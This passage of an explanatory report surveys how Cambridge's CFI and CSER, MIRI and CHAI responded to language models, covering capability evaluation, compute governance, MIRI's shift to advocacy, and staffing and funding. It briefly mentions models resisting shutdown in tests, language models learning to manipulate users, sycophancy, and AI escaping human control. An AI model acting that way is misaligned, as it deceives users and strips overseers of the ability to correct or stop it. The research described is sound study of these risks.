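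| Near and large | 95% | 95% |
| Far and large | 90% | 29% |
| Near and small | 29% | 90% |
| Far and small | 27% | 27% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

Agent A has trouble seeing and agent B has trouble navigating, but they have the same average score and do equally badly on the hardest task. The difference matters when predicting how each will do with large food on the far side of a new arena.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method and applied it to 68 agents from the competition. They used 69 simple tasks in which the food varied in size, distance and direction. Leaving out an agent's preference for left or right and some random noise, their model is roughly

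$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\text{navigation ability} - \text{distance}) \times \sigma(\text{visual ability} - \text{smallness}),$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They multiplied the two parts because good eyesight can't make up for an inability to move, or the reverse. A computer then worked backwards from each agent's successes and failures to the abilities that would best explain them. The two abilities tended to go together, but some agents in the middle of the range were noticeably better at one than the other.

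The method estimates each agent's abilities from that agent's results alone. Standard methods for human tests compare people with one another, so a person's ability score depends on who else took the test. That works reasonably well for people, because the population changes slowly, but AI developers release new systems every few months. The method's drawback is that someone has to work out what each task demands and how the demands combine. That was manageable when the agent was a ball looking for food, but a language model can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words.

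### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had language models control the ball. The model received a picture of the arena and replied with short commands to go a certain distance, turn by a certain angle, or think aloud. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro without extra training. Each attempted 40 tasks, four from each category, that 59 children aged six to ten had completed in an earlier study.

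The models could do this kind of task, but the children did better. Mecattaf and colleagues consider the test more realistic than written questions about physics, which a model may answer from text it was trained on. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, though, because they saw nothing while a command was running, so they couldn't correct the ball's path as children could when momentum carried it a little further than instructed. All three models are also about two years old, so we can infer little from the result about how current models would do.

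### Errors on easy questions

José Hernández-Orallo, who had helped to design the animal tests, also studied the reliability of language models with colleagues in Valencia and Cambridge. People who rely on a machine need some idea of when it will fail, and they usually assume that if it can do hard things, it can do easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this assumption in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024.

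"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" compared models within several families as developers made them larger and trained them further, including on human feedback. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But the larger, more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions that users could count on them to answer correctly. They also tended to attempt questions beyond their ability instead of declining, and their answers could still depend on how the user phrased the question. "Less reliable" here means that users have trouble telling which answers to trust, not that the models are less accurate overall.

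This is a practical problem even if errors on easy questions are rare. Suppose someone gives a model 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones and checks only the hard ones. If the model gets 2% of the easy questions wrong, 18 wrong answers go unnoticed. Checking every answer may not help enough either. Schellaert, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, says that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and miss errors. Raters in RLHF would have the same weakness.

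The evidence on newer models is weak. Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples of the same problems in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. These examples were chosen, so they show that the models can make such errors but not how often, and all four models date from 2024. One part of the finding seems to hold for a later model, since more reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini ask fewer clarifying questions in the 2026 experiments. The models of 2025 and 2026 are surely more accurate on the original questions, but greater accuracy alone wouldn't show that their remaining errors occur where people expect them.

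### General scales

Predicting errors requires a measure of difficulty that works for any question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed 18 such scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Seven of the 25 authors gave CFI as an affiliation. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a person. Each scale starts at 0, for tasks that don't need the ability, and has written descriptions and examples up to level 5 and above.

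For example, psychologists test children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. This test might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with numbers.

A language model can apply these scales, so an expert does not have to analyse every task. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels agreed on by five people.

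The researchers define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model answers 99% of level-2 questions correctly, 93% at level 3, 70% at level 4 and 30% at level 5, its ability is about 4.5. It would score 73% on a test with equal numbers of questions from each level, and 47% on a test where 70% of the questions were level 5 and the rest were split evenly among the other levels. The score depends partly on the mix of questions, but ability is meant to be a property of the model and would be about 4.5 on both tests.

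Real questions often require several abilities at once, so a model may fail a physics question because it can't do the algebra. For each level of a scale, Zhou and colleagues therefore counted only questions that didn't demand a higher level of anything else. That left 3,785 questions for measuring the 405-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge of natural science. The model scored 62% on them, and its ability on the scale was 4.3.

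They compared 15 models, from small ones of the GPT-3 generation to o1. Larger models knew more. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and answering questions about other people's minds. The last result is shaky because it rests on only about 300 questions. They also found that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claim. For example, a civil-service exam meant to test logical reasoning was also considerably demanding on most of the other scales.

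They trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a particular language model would answer it correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A Llama model that they had fine-tuned to make these predictions from the question's text also scored 84%. On types of task missing from its training, the program scored 81% and the fine-tuned Llama 79%. On entirely new benchmarks the program fell to 75%, but the alternatives fell much further. Excluding the one-time work of rating the questions, the program took four seconds to train for each language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the fine-tuned Llama.

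A company could use a prediction like this to decide when to pass a request to a person. But the predictions may fail for the newest systems, which would make them much less useful. On new benchmarks, they got worse mainly for the reasoning models. The collection also had too few questions that were hard for the best models, which still answered many level-5 questions correctly. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but anyone adding levels 6 and 7 would have to describe such questions, and the rater would have to recognise them. The findings about o1 may not carry over to models of 2026 that work for hours with tools, because the questions hardly cover that kind of work.

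Zhou and colleagues treat the levels as a scale with a meaningful zero and equal steps, but written descriptions can't guarantee that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The method can still be useful if it predicts well, and other researchers have begun to use it. *Scales++* (2025) adapted 16 of the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, so that testing a model needs less computation.

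The researchers recast their earlier work by testing language models instead of the ball in the arena, while still inferring abilities from graded tasks. They had begun before ChatGPT, with Hernández-Orallo, Burden and others publishing *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* earlier in 2022. CFI's research as a whole is much broader, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* lists CFI topics including automated warfare, discrimination, consciousness and democracy. CFI's staff now also include Lucius Caviola, who studied attitudes to AI consciousness at GPI.

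### Computing power as a target for regulation

CSER and CFI run a joint programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility, or AI:FAR. It aims to understand how AI could have extreme or lasting effects on society, and to get policies adopted that improve those effects. AI:FAR's academic papers include several reports that CSER researchers wrote with large groups from elsewhere, such as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its 19 authors include Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin of CSER and researchers from GovAI. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the report, chips and data centres may be the most effective targets for policies that reduce AI's risks.

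The reason is mostly physical. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it in minutes and store it on a few disks, and the same is true of training data. Chips are harder to hide and impossible to copy:

- Governments can detect them, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling.
- Governments can restrict them, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so controls on those companies affect nearly everyone.
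- Governments can count them, and the number of chips, their speed and the time they run set a limit on how much computation a developer can do.

Suppose a government wants to know about every training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations. A chip that can do $10^{15}$ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, does about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations in 90 days. A developer would need about 32,000 such chips to reach the threshold in that time. At one kilowatt each, they would use 32 megawatts before cooling, enough for the electricity supplier to notice.

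Better training methods weaken this kind of rule. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an equally capable system would need only 1,000 chips after five years. A regulator could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover more and more companies and universities doing harmless work. Computation is also a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. A training threshold also doesn't count the computation that reasoning models and long-running agents use after training.

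Other objections concern what controls would do if they worked. Cloud companies might have to report what their customers are computing, which would threaten privacy and trade secrets. A government that decides who gets chips has great power over who can build AI, and large companies can afford to comply with rules that would stop a small one. A country that can't buy chips also has a strong reason to learn to make them, and once it can, the controls stop working. These objections are stronger against refusing to sell chips than against tracking the largest concentrations of them.

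Language models gave CSER researchers a reason to extend work on AI hardware that they had started before ChatGPT. In 2022 Belfield co-wrote an essay on competition law and the companies that supply AI hardware. That year Avin and Jess Whittlestone, with others, also sent evidence to a British government review of computing.

### Doubts about an AI race

Controls on chips can also increase the rivalry that makes AI more dangerous. If one country denies chips to another, the second may conclude it is in a race and cut corners on safety to catch up. CSER's researchers were questioning talk of such races before ChatGPT. AI:FAR lists two essays that Belfield published in 2022, one of them a warning to policymakers about claims of new arms races. The other, *Are you really in a race?*, uses the stories of the physicist Leo Szilárd and the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg.

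Szilárd urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy when American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Both rivals turned out to be well behind. People who believe they are in a race can therefore create one, or keep racing after the other side has dropped out.

The analogy is weaker for the public side of AI competition. Several companies and at least two governments openly say they want to lead in AI, and outsiders can compare their products because they are on sale, so people are less likely to imagine a race that doesn't exist. Belfield's examples are more useful for what is kept secret, such as what a military programme can do or how close a rival is to automating AI research, where officials might again assume the worst.

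Avin approached the subject through the role-play exercises he had been running since before GPT-3. In 2024 he and three co-authors published *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Games like these can show players how sensible decisions by each side lead to a bad result for both. They are poor evidence of what real governments will do, because the players know nobody will suffer for their mistakes.

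### CSER in a larger institute

The university has since placed CSER in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CSER kept its name and its own director. The institute does research and runs postgraduate degrees. As of May 2026, its *People* page lists Stephen Cave as co-director of the institute and academic director of CFI, and Rachel Adams as CFI's executive director.

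CSER had difficulty keeping a director. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its interim director, stepped down in 2023 to focus more on AI governance and safety. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, succeeded him. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, paid for a full five-year post. The institute says in its grant listing, *University of Cambridge*, that CSER couldn't have recruited a director without the money. Connelly returned to Columbia after less than two years to take a senior job on AI.

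CSER then advertised a one-year post for a director. According to the advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, the post could become permanent only if a new master's degree in global risk and resilience succeeded. The director would also have to lead efforts to secure the centre's long-term place in the university.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, took over as director in March 2025 and still held the post in June 2026. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* lists her subjects as nuclear war, climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She is finishing a book on "computational tyranny", about digital media taking over more of human communication. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* carried her warning about a new nuclear arms race, as the university helped launch an open course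 on nuclear weapons. Avin was still working on AI at CSER that month.

### What a broad remit did for CSER

CSER's broad remit helped it in some ways to respond to language models. Staff who already advised governments could apply the same skills to a new technology without anyone giving up work on pandemics or volcanoes. In 2023 alone, CSER and AI:FAR researchers co-wrote reports on regulating the most advanced models, testing them for extreme risks, and certifying countries' rules for civilian AI. Knowledge of other dangers was also useful, since arms control offers some experience of counting and restricting dangerous equipment. Amadae and Avin had written a chapter on machine learning and nuclear weapons in 2019, six years before Amadae became director.

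But there is also evidence that the centre as a whole was slow to adapt. As late as November 2025, CSER's public introduction to the subject, *Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero as its example of progress. It described most current AI as "narrow" and unable to take on broader challenges without significant redesign, which had not been a good description of the leading systems for years. The same page listed papers on language models and the computing-power report, so the researchers had moved on but nobody had rewritten the introduction. By early 2025, several of the people CSER listed under AI were former staff or affiliates.

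Of the 13 papers that AI:FAR dates to 2024, three mention language models in the title, and one of those is about political bias in news. The titles understate the shift to language models, since the report on computing power is about the companies that build them. Still, most of the influential policy reports had many authors from other institutions, and CSER's contribution to each may have been modest. A centre devoted to AI would probably have hired more people for this work after 2022, as GovAI did.

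CSER's broad remit seems to have protected the centre more than it held back individual researchers. Its AI researchers needed no permission to write about language models, and some did so early. The centre didn't need this work from them, because its other subjects gave it enough to do and it chose two successive directors who were not AI specialists. Its future in the university also depends partly on students wanting a degree that covers many kinds of catastrophe, so its leaders have little reason to narrow the subject to AI.

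## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a comparison without a host university

MIRI did not belong to a university faculty that could freeze its hiring. Its leaders could move staff, close a team or offer a million dollars to outsiders as soon as they decided to. If university rules were what mainly kept older groups from working on language models, MIRI should have found it easiest to start. It made one notable attempt to work on them, and today it does only a small amount of technical alignment research.

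### What agent foundations was for

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on what it called agent foundations. This research sought a mathematical account of reasoning and goals in embedded agents, which are part of their own environment and may alter their own hardware or build better machines to take over their jobs.

MIRI's researchers call one part of this problem tiling. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes it as the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe. The hard part is deciding whether to trust something at least as intelligent as the agent, not copying the properties. The agent can't predict in detail what that thing will do, so it needs general grounds for trust.

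Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Write $P$ for "this action is safe" and $\Box P$ for "$P$ has a proof". To trust the successor, the agent needs to know that $\Box P \to P$, meaning that a proof of safety implies safety, for actions it hasn't examined. But by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system of proof can establish $\Box P \to P$ about its own proofs only if it can already prove $P$. The agent must therefore either check every action itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor, or give the successor a weaker system of proof. After enough generations, the system would be able to prove very little. MIRI's researchers looked for ways around this problem, partly by replacing proof with probability.

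MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) listed two other lines of work as the institute's most interesting public research that year. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is for an agent whose list of possible worlds may leave out the true one, as is normal for a machine smaller than the world around it. The agent considers sets of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation, rather than as fixed.

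### Why language models gave it little to attach to

These theories deal with concepts such as beliefs, goals and rules for accepting a successor. Pretraining uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers to improve the model's predictions, and nobody labels any of those numbers as a goal. MIRI (2025) summarizes this as "grown, not crafted".

A theorem about agents that prove their successors safe doesn't help a researcher who can't tell what GPT-3 believes, and GPT-3 did not build successors. It is also unclear whether the agent would be the network, a single conversation, or the character the model plays in that conversation. Researchers can use Cartesian frames to state this question precisely, but they would need much more to answer it for a particular network.

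None of this shows the theory was false. Some of MIRI's thinking also applies regardless of how developers build a machine, including the objection that an assistant would stop deferring to people once it had learned all it could about what they want.

### The failure MIRI announced in 2020

In 2017, three years before GPT-3, MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to a more engineering-heavy programme that it mostly kept secret. Nate Soares said he was most excited by an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. In December 2020 he wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to keep their main efforts on it. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

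MIRI did not mention GPT-3 in that announcement. Soares complained that the work was going too slowly, given how soon human-level AI might arrive. GPT-3 may well have affected his estimate of when that would happen. The rival method's impressive results must also have counted against the work, since any alternative would have had to catch up. But MIRI did not give this as a reason, and its agent-foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022.

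MIRI had no university to slow it down, but its own secrecy rule may have done some of the damage. Demski thinks secrecy slowed research significantly by depriving researchers of feedback, though others at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret results would ever change anything.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI's main public experiment with language models began in November 2021. It was meant to test whether training a model to write down its thoughts would make the model easier to understand (MIRI, 2021). MIRI chose text adventure games, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master", in this case the model, writes what happens next.

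In MIRI's sample, the player is at a magical academy and hears a distant shout. Notes that the player can't see explain that another student, Morven, has just discovered a zombie and will attack it with fire. The player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. Anyone who has read the notes can see why the model would write that line.

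The plan had three stages:

1. Authors would write about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, with around 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story per step.
2. MIRI would retrain a large language model in two modes. One would predict the next thought from the story so far, and the other would use that thought to write the next piece of story.
3. Researchers would check whether an outsider who read the thoughts could predict the story, and whether changing a thought changed the story in a controllable way.

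One such story comes to about 300,000 words, which MIRI estimated would take two months of skilled work. It offered \$20,000 for each of the first ten and a total of \$1 million for the next hundred. Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depended on readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted to gather evidence and find people who could run projects. MIRI had tried this project privately earlier in 2021 and made slow progress. Soares described MIRI's capacity to carry out such work as its main bottleneck.

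By January 2022, MIRI had a partial story that it considered successful. In March 2023, it stopped offering the \$20,000 prizes and halved the rate for new work to \$10 a step. It shut the project down in May 2024 and posted a one-line notice that included no results.

MIRI had picked a good question, but its way of answering it turned out to be expensive. Other researchers found that large models would often write out their reasoning if simply asked, and companies later trained models to do this by rewarding correct final answers. It is harder to tell whether the written thoughts produce the answer, a doubt Williams and colleagues also raised about their therapy chatbot. MIRI's third stage, in which researchers change a thought and see what happens, was a sensible way to test this.

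### From research to persuasion

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. A few months later its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, stated the objective as "Shut it Down". She explained that MIRI would not soften the message to win allies, because it expected ordinary political bargaining to produce laws too weak to prevent human extinction.

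Bourgon's case rested on MIRI's view that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment before someone built a system that could escape human control. In a late 2023 poll that included most of MIRI's researchers, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. Even a correct theory of alignment would come too late if it needed 30 years and only nine remained. Hiring a few more theorists wouldn't close that gap, but a long halt might.

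Language models affected both sides of the calculation, regardless of whether agent foundations could describe them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, so the deadline seemed closer. The public response also made a political solution look less hopeless. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

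Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason, which is harder to assess. They believe people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. If they are right, even a long halt alone wouldn't make MIRI's old research worth resuming.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote to the strategy that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental researchers and more work on safety standards, and expected technical evidence to persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments. One reader of MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that the institute would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

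The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, doubted that its work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it operate independently with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

By late 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The governance team had drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI reports that members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. In 2026 MIRI added policy memos and a news channel, AI StopWatch.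 According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, Soares held in October 2026 that governments should halt the training of general-purpose AI, while researchers concentrate on specialised uses such as cancer research.

### The dispute over the theory

Several of the theorists who left MIRI have continued their work elsewhere. Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat now work at Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment-theory group, launched it in June under the name Sequent. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, argues for continuing the work because AI developers, unlike most engineers, can't reason precisely about situations they haven't seen. He wants a theory that lets them ask what a superintelligent system will do after it has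 learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents.

On this view, it doesn't matter much that the theory fits GPT-3 badly, as long as it fits later systems. That is a reasonable defence, but if those systems also come from gradient descent, someone will still have to connect the theory's terms to things researchers can measure in a network. The new team is working on what concepts are, which might eventually help with this.

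Gillen concedes MIRI's main point. He thinks his own work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally considers delaying it a higher priority than technical research. He disagrees with MIRI's leaders mostly about whether a few theorists should continue their research in the meantime.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy was more hopeful and thought people might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then progress came suddenly. This comparison is a good reason not to judge the whole subject by MIRI's failure, but a weaker reason to expect success by any particular date.

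Language models may also speed up the research itself. Resolution plans to automate much of its work, and argues that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" because theory helps researchers decide which machine-generated ideas to pursue. Gillen isn't sure how much automation will help his team, and before joining he worried that such work might also speed up AI development. Resolution has plenty of money to test the approach. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant about 22 times as large as MIRI's spending in 2025.

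The more common optimistic argument is that language models have already made alignment easier, because they learn a lot about human values from text and usually do as they are told. In the shutdown tests that Thorstad reviewed, for example, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. MIRI's leaders think most research of this kind misses or assumes away the central difficulties of controlling something smarter than people. Experiments on weaker systems can't settle that directly, but they should still count as some evidence. Another commenter told MIRI that if alignment turned out to be easier than MIRI claimed, people would be right to trust the institute less on other subjects too.

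### What independence did for MIRI

MIRI used its freedom from a host university to offer outsiders money to hire writers. Jan Kulveit, at Oxford, could not accept a donation that he would have spent partly on outside engineers. When MIRI's leaders lost faith in their research, they turned the institute into a different kind of organisation, whereas FHI closed.

But this freedom did not lead to much research on language models. MIRI had the money for the Visible Thoughts Project but lacked people to lead it. FHI might have had the same trouble even if Oxford had let it hire. CHAI's researchers, who worked inside a university, published far more on language models than MIRI did, so a host university can't be a decisive obstacle.

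MIRI's choices are also poor evidence of how language models affected theorists in general, because so much depended on two people. Researchers at FHI mostly picked their own topics, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored MIRI's agent-foundations team, and it ended because they were pessimistic. Demski saw the same progress in AI but continued working on the theory.

MIRI's funding also complicates the comparison. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 allowed it to go six years without a fundraiser, so its leaders could change strategy before asking the public for support. Its 2025 fundraiser raised \$3.4 million towards a goal of \$6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Two large gifts followed, including \$10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In a discussion of the fundraiser, a MIRI employee said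 the institute looks for donors who will let it try odd things without justifying each one. A centre funded by grants for particular projects would have had much less freedom to change strategy as MIRI did, even without a host university.

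## Staff, computing power and money

MIRI had the money for its language-model experiment but too few people to run it. CHAI had plenty of able researchers, but companies and other universities kept hiring them. CHAI also had a large grant for its own computers, which no other group covered here is known to have had. Comparing the groups' staff, computers and funding suggests how much each of these limited them.

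### Who left, and when

| Person | Earlier position | New position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Doctoral student, CHAI | Assistant professor, Princeton | Summer 2020 |
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student, CHAI | Research scientist, DeepMind | By January 2021 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, CHAI | Assistant professor, MIT | July 2021 |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of FHI's governance team | Senior post, DeepMind | 2021 |
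| Michael Dennis | Doctoral student, CHAI | DeepMind | By May 2023 |
| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student, CHAI | Founder, FAR AI | By May 2023 |
| Anca Dragan | Associate professor, Berkeley | Director of AI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | December 2023 |

CHAI (2020) announced the jobs of Fisac, Shah and Hadfield-Menell together in July 2020, within two months of GPT-3's release. Universities usually take most of a year to appoint a professor, so GPT-3 is very unlikely to have caused these moves. Shah's thesis was also about the older kind of AI system. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), its main idea is that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an AI system can learn something about their preferences by observing it. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have avoided knocking it over.

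Dragan's move to industry is different, because she gave progress in AI as her reason. She was taking leave from Berkeley after eight years there, and told an audience of alignment researchers that "with capability increases" it was time for her to contribute in industry as well (Dragan, 2023, *Optimized Misalignment*). She did not mention computing power or university rules.

Dragan spent the rest of that talk on a problem she had brought from Berkeley to her new employer, the model of human behaviour that value learning relies on. She called the usual model, which treats people as noisily rational, "completely wrong". Her group had found that a human model can be almost right and still produce a disastrously wrong reward function, depending on where the error is. They had also found that a better human model guarantees a better reward function if the probability of each human action is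 log-concave in the reward parameters, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards as the parameters change. Dragan thought real behaviour probably fails this condition, but not by much. She admitted that she had made only a little progress in years of work on modelling people, and she hoped that large models would help because they capture human behaviour better.

The number of departures from CHAI overstates what it lost, because people who left kept working with it. Hadfield-Menell was at MIT when he and two Berkeley researchers proved that reward models rank answers by Borda count. Dragan was a senior author of the 2025 Minecraft paper, which gives Berkeley as her affiliation, and CHAI's *Our People* still lists her as faculty.

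Some researchers moved between the older groups, or into them. Michael Cohen, whom Sandberg names among FHI's staff, went to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher and led the critique of KL penalties. Lucius Caviola went from GPI to CFI. Lorenzo Pacchiardi had evaluated language models before he joined CFI to work on testing AI capabilities, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*. His appointment suggests that CFI's testing group wanted to evaluate language models next.

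CHAI's appointments show a less clear move towards language models. Its staff page lists seven research fellows, and the six whose profiles describe their work cover topics such as planning, AI policy and how systems handle unfamiliar inputs. Khanh Nguyen's work is the closest to current practice, because he trained text generators on human ratings before companies made the method popular. His profile, however, emphasises agents that communicate with people. The page is weak evidence because CHAI seems to update it only occasionally, and it still lists one professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

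### Changed minds or changed members

A group can shift toward language models through staff turnover alone. Suppose two of a group's ten researchers study language models. Five of the other eight finish their doctorates and leave, and four of the five newcomers study language models. The share has risen from 20% to 60%, although no one has changed topic. The share would also be 60% if all ten had stayed and four had switched to language models. Counting papers can't distinguish these cases, so one has to follow individual researchers.

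Some researchers at CHAI switched to language models. The publication list in Russell (2023), *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, includes Micah Carroll's work on how recommender systems shift their users' preferences. By 2024 he was studying a similar question, how language models learn to manipulate users. Rachel Freedman was working on how a machine should learn from several teachers with different expertise, and by 2024 she was working on reducing sycophancy in reward models. Lawrence Chan had switched earlier. By May 2023 he had co-written two working papers, one comparing language models with people at predicting the next token and one on the alignment problem from the perspective of deep learning.

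The centre's stated agenda changed much less. Assistance games come first in both its 2020 plans (CHAI, 2020) and its 2023 agenda. Between the two, several of the students who had developed the theory graduated, but Russell, the centre's director, stayed. His framework was broad enough for students to study language models without rewriting it.

At MIRI, the leaders changed their minds, and the theorists who still held the earlier view left. Both organizations had heavy turnover, so someone who looked only at staff lists could easily conclude that the same thing had happened at each.

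### Research without a large model

One option for a researcher who can't train a large language model is theory, which needs almost no computing power. Lang and colleagues, for example, relied mostly on proofs to study raters who see only part of an AI's work, and checked their results with small simulations.

Another option is to use a company's model over the internet. Lin and Evans did this at Oxford, with free academic access. The Cambridge researchers who had language models control a ball in an arena also used commercial models without training them. This takes no special hardware, but researchers usually can't see inside the model, and they can fine-tune it only if the company offers that service. If the company withdraws the model, nobody outside it can repeat the experiment.

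Fine-tuning an open model gives more control, and its cost depends mainly on the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the user-feedback experiments takes up 16 gigabytes, so it can run on one good graphics card. Training it takes more memory, because the computer also has to store how each parameter should change and a record of its recent changes. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

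| Model size | Memory to run | Memory to train | 80-gigabyte cards to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 128 GB | 2 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 350 GB | 2,800 GB | 35 |
| 405 billion (the largest Llama tested in Cambridge) | 810 GB | 6,480 GB | 81 |

These are minimum figures, because processing text also takes memory. Researchers can reduce them a lot by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. Even so, the memory requirements make it fairly clear why academics who trained models mostly chose small ones.

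The remaining option is to build a small artificial world, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for AssistanceZero. They wanted a game that was "tractable for academic labs", but Minecraft is slow and needs a lot of computing power, so they wrote their own simulator. It runs about 100 times as fast on a single processor core and connects to the real game only when people want to play or watch. The network is also small. If each of its six main blocks contains the usual two layers, it has about 6 million parameters, roughly 1/29,000 as many as GPT-3.

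Each run needed little computing power, so the researchers could do many of them. They compared 21 versions of the standard algorithm before concluding that it barely helped. They tried 540 combinations of settings for the competing assistant, which imitated a human expert, so it would be hard to argue that they neglected it. They also trained a separate assistant with each of their eight simulated humans and tested it with the other seven. Few universities could repeat experiments so often with a large language model, and with only one or two runs it is hard to tell whether a poor result is due to the method or to chance.

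Their proposal for chatbots would take far more computing power than RLHF on single replies, which needs one reply and one score for each reward. In a conversation with five exchanges, the assistant writes five replies, the simulated user writes five messages and a judge gives one verdict. That makes 11 calls to a language model for a single reward, and there is more text to process as the conversation grows. Laidlaw and colleagues left this version to future work. The computing power it needs may well have been part of the reason, though they don't say so.

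### What the funders asked for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of FHI and CHAI. Some of its support for CHAI went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires people and buys equipment for university research groups.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | \$5.6 million over five years | Launching the centre |
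| FHI | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| FHI | 2018 | £13.3 million | Unrestricted |
| CHAI | November 2019 | \$0.2 million over two years | Graduate students and postdocs |
| BERI, for CHAI | After January 2019 | \$0.7 million over two years | Machine-learning researchers and other support |
| CHAI | January 2021 | \$12.0 million over five years | More research and student training |
| BERI, for CHAI | After November 2019 | \$1.1 million | Computer cluster and part-time administrator |
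| BERI, for CHAI | After February 2022 | \$1.05 million over two years | Interns' stipends, software and computing |

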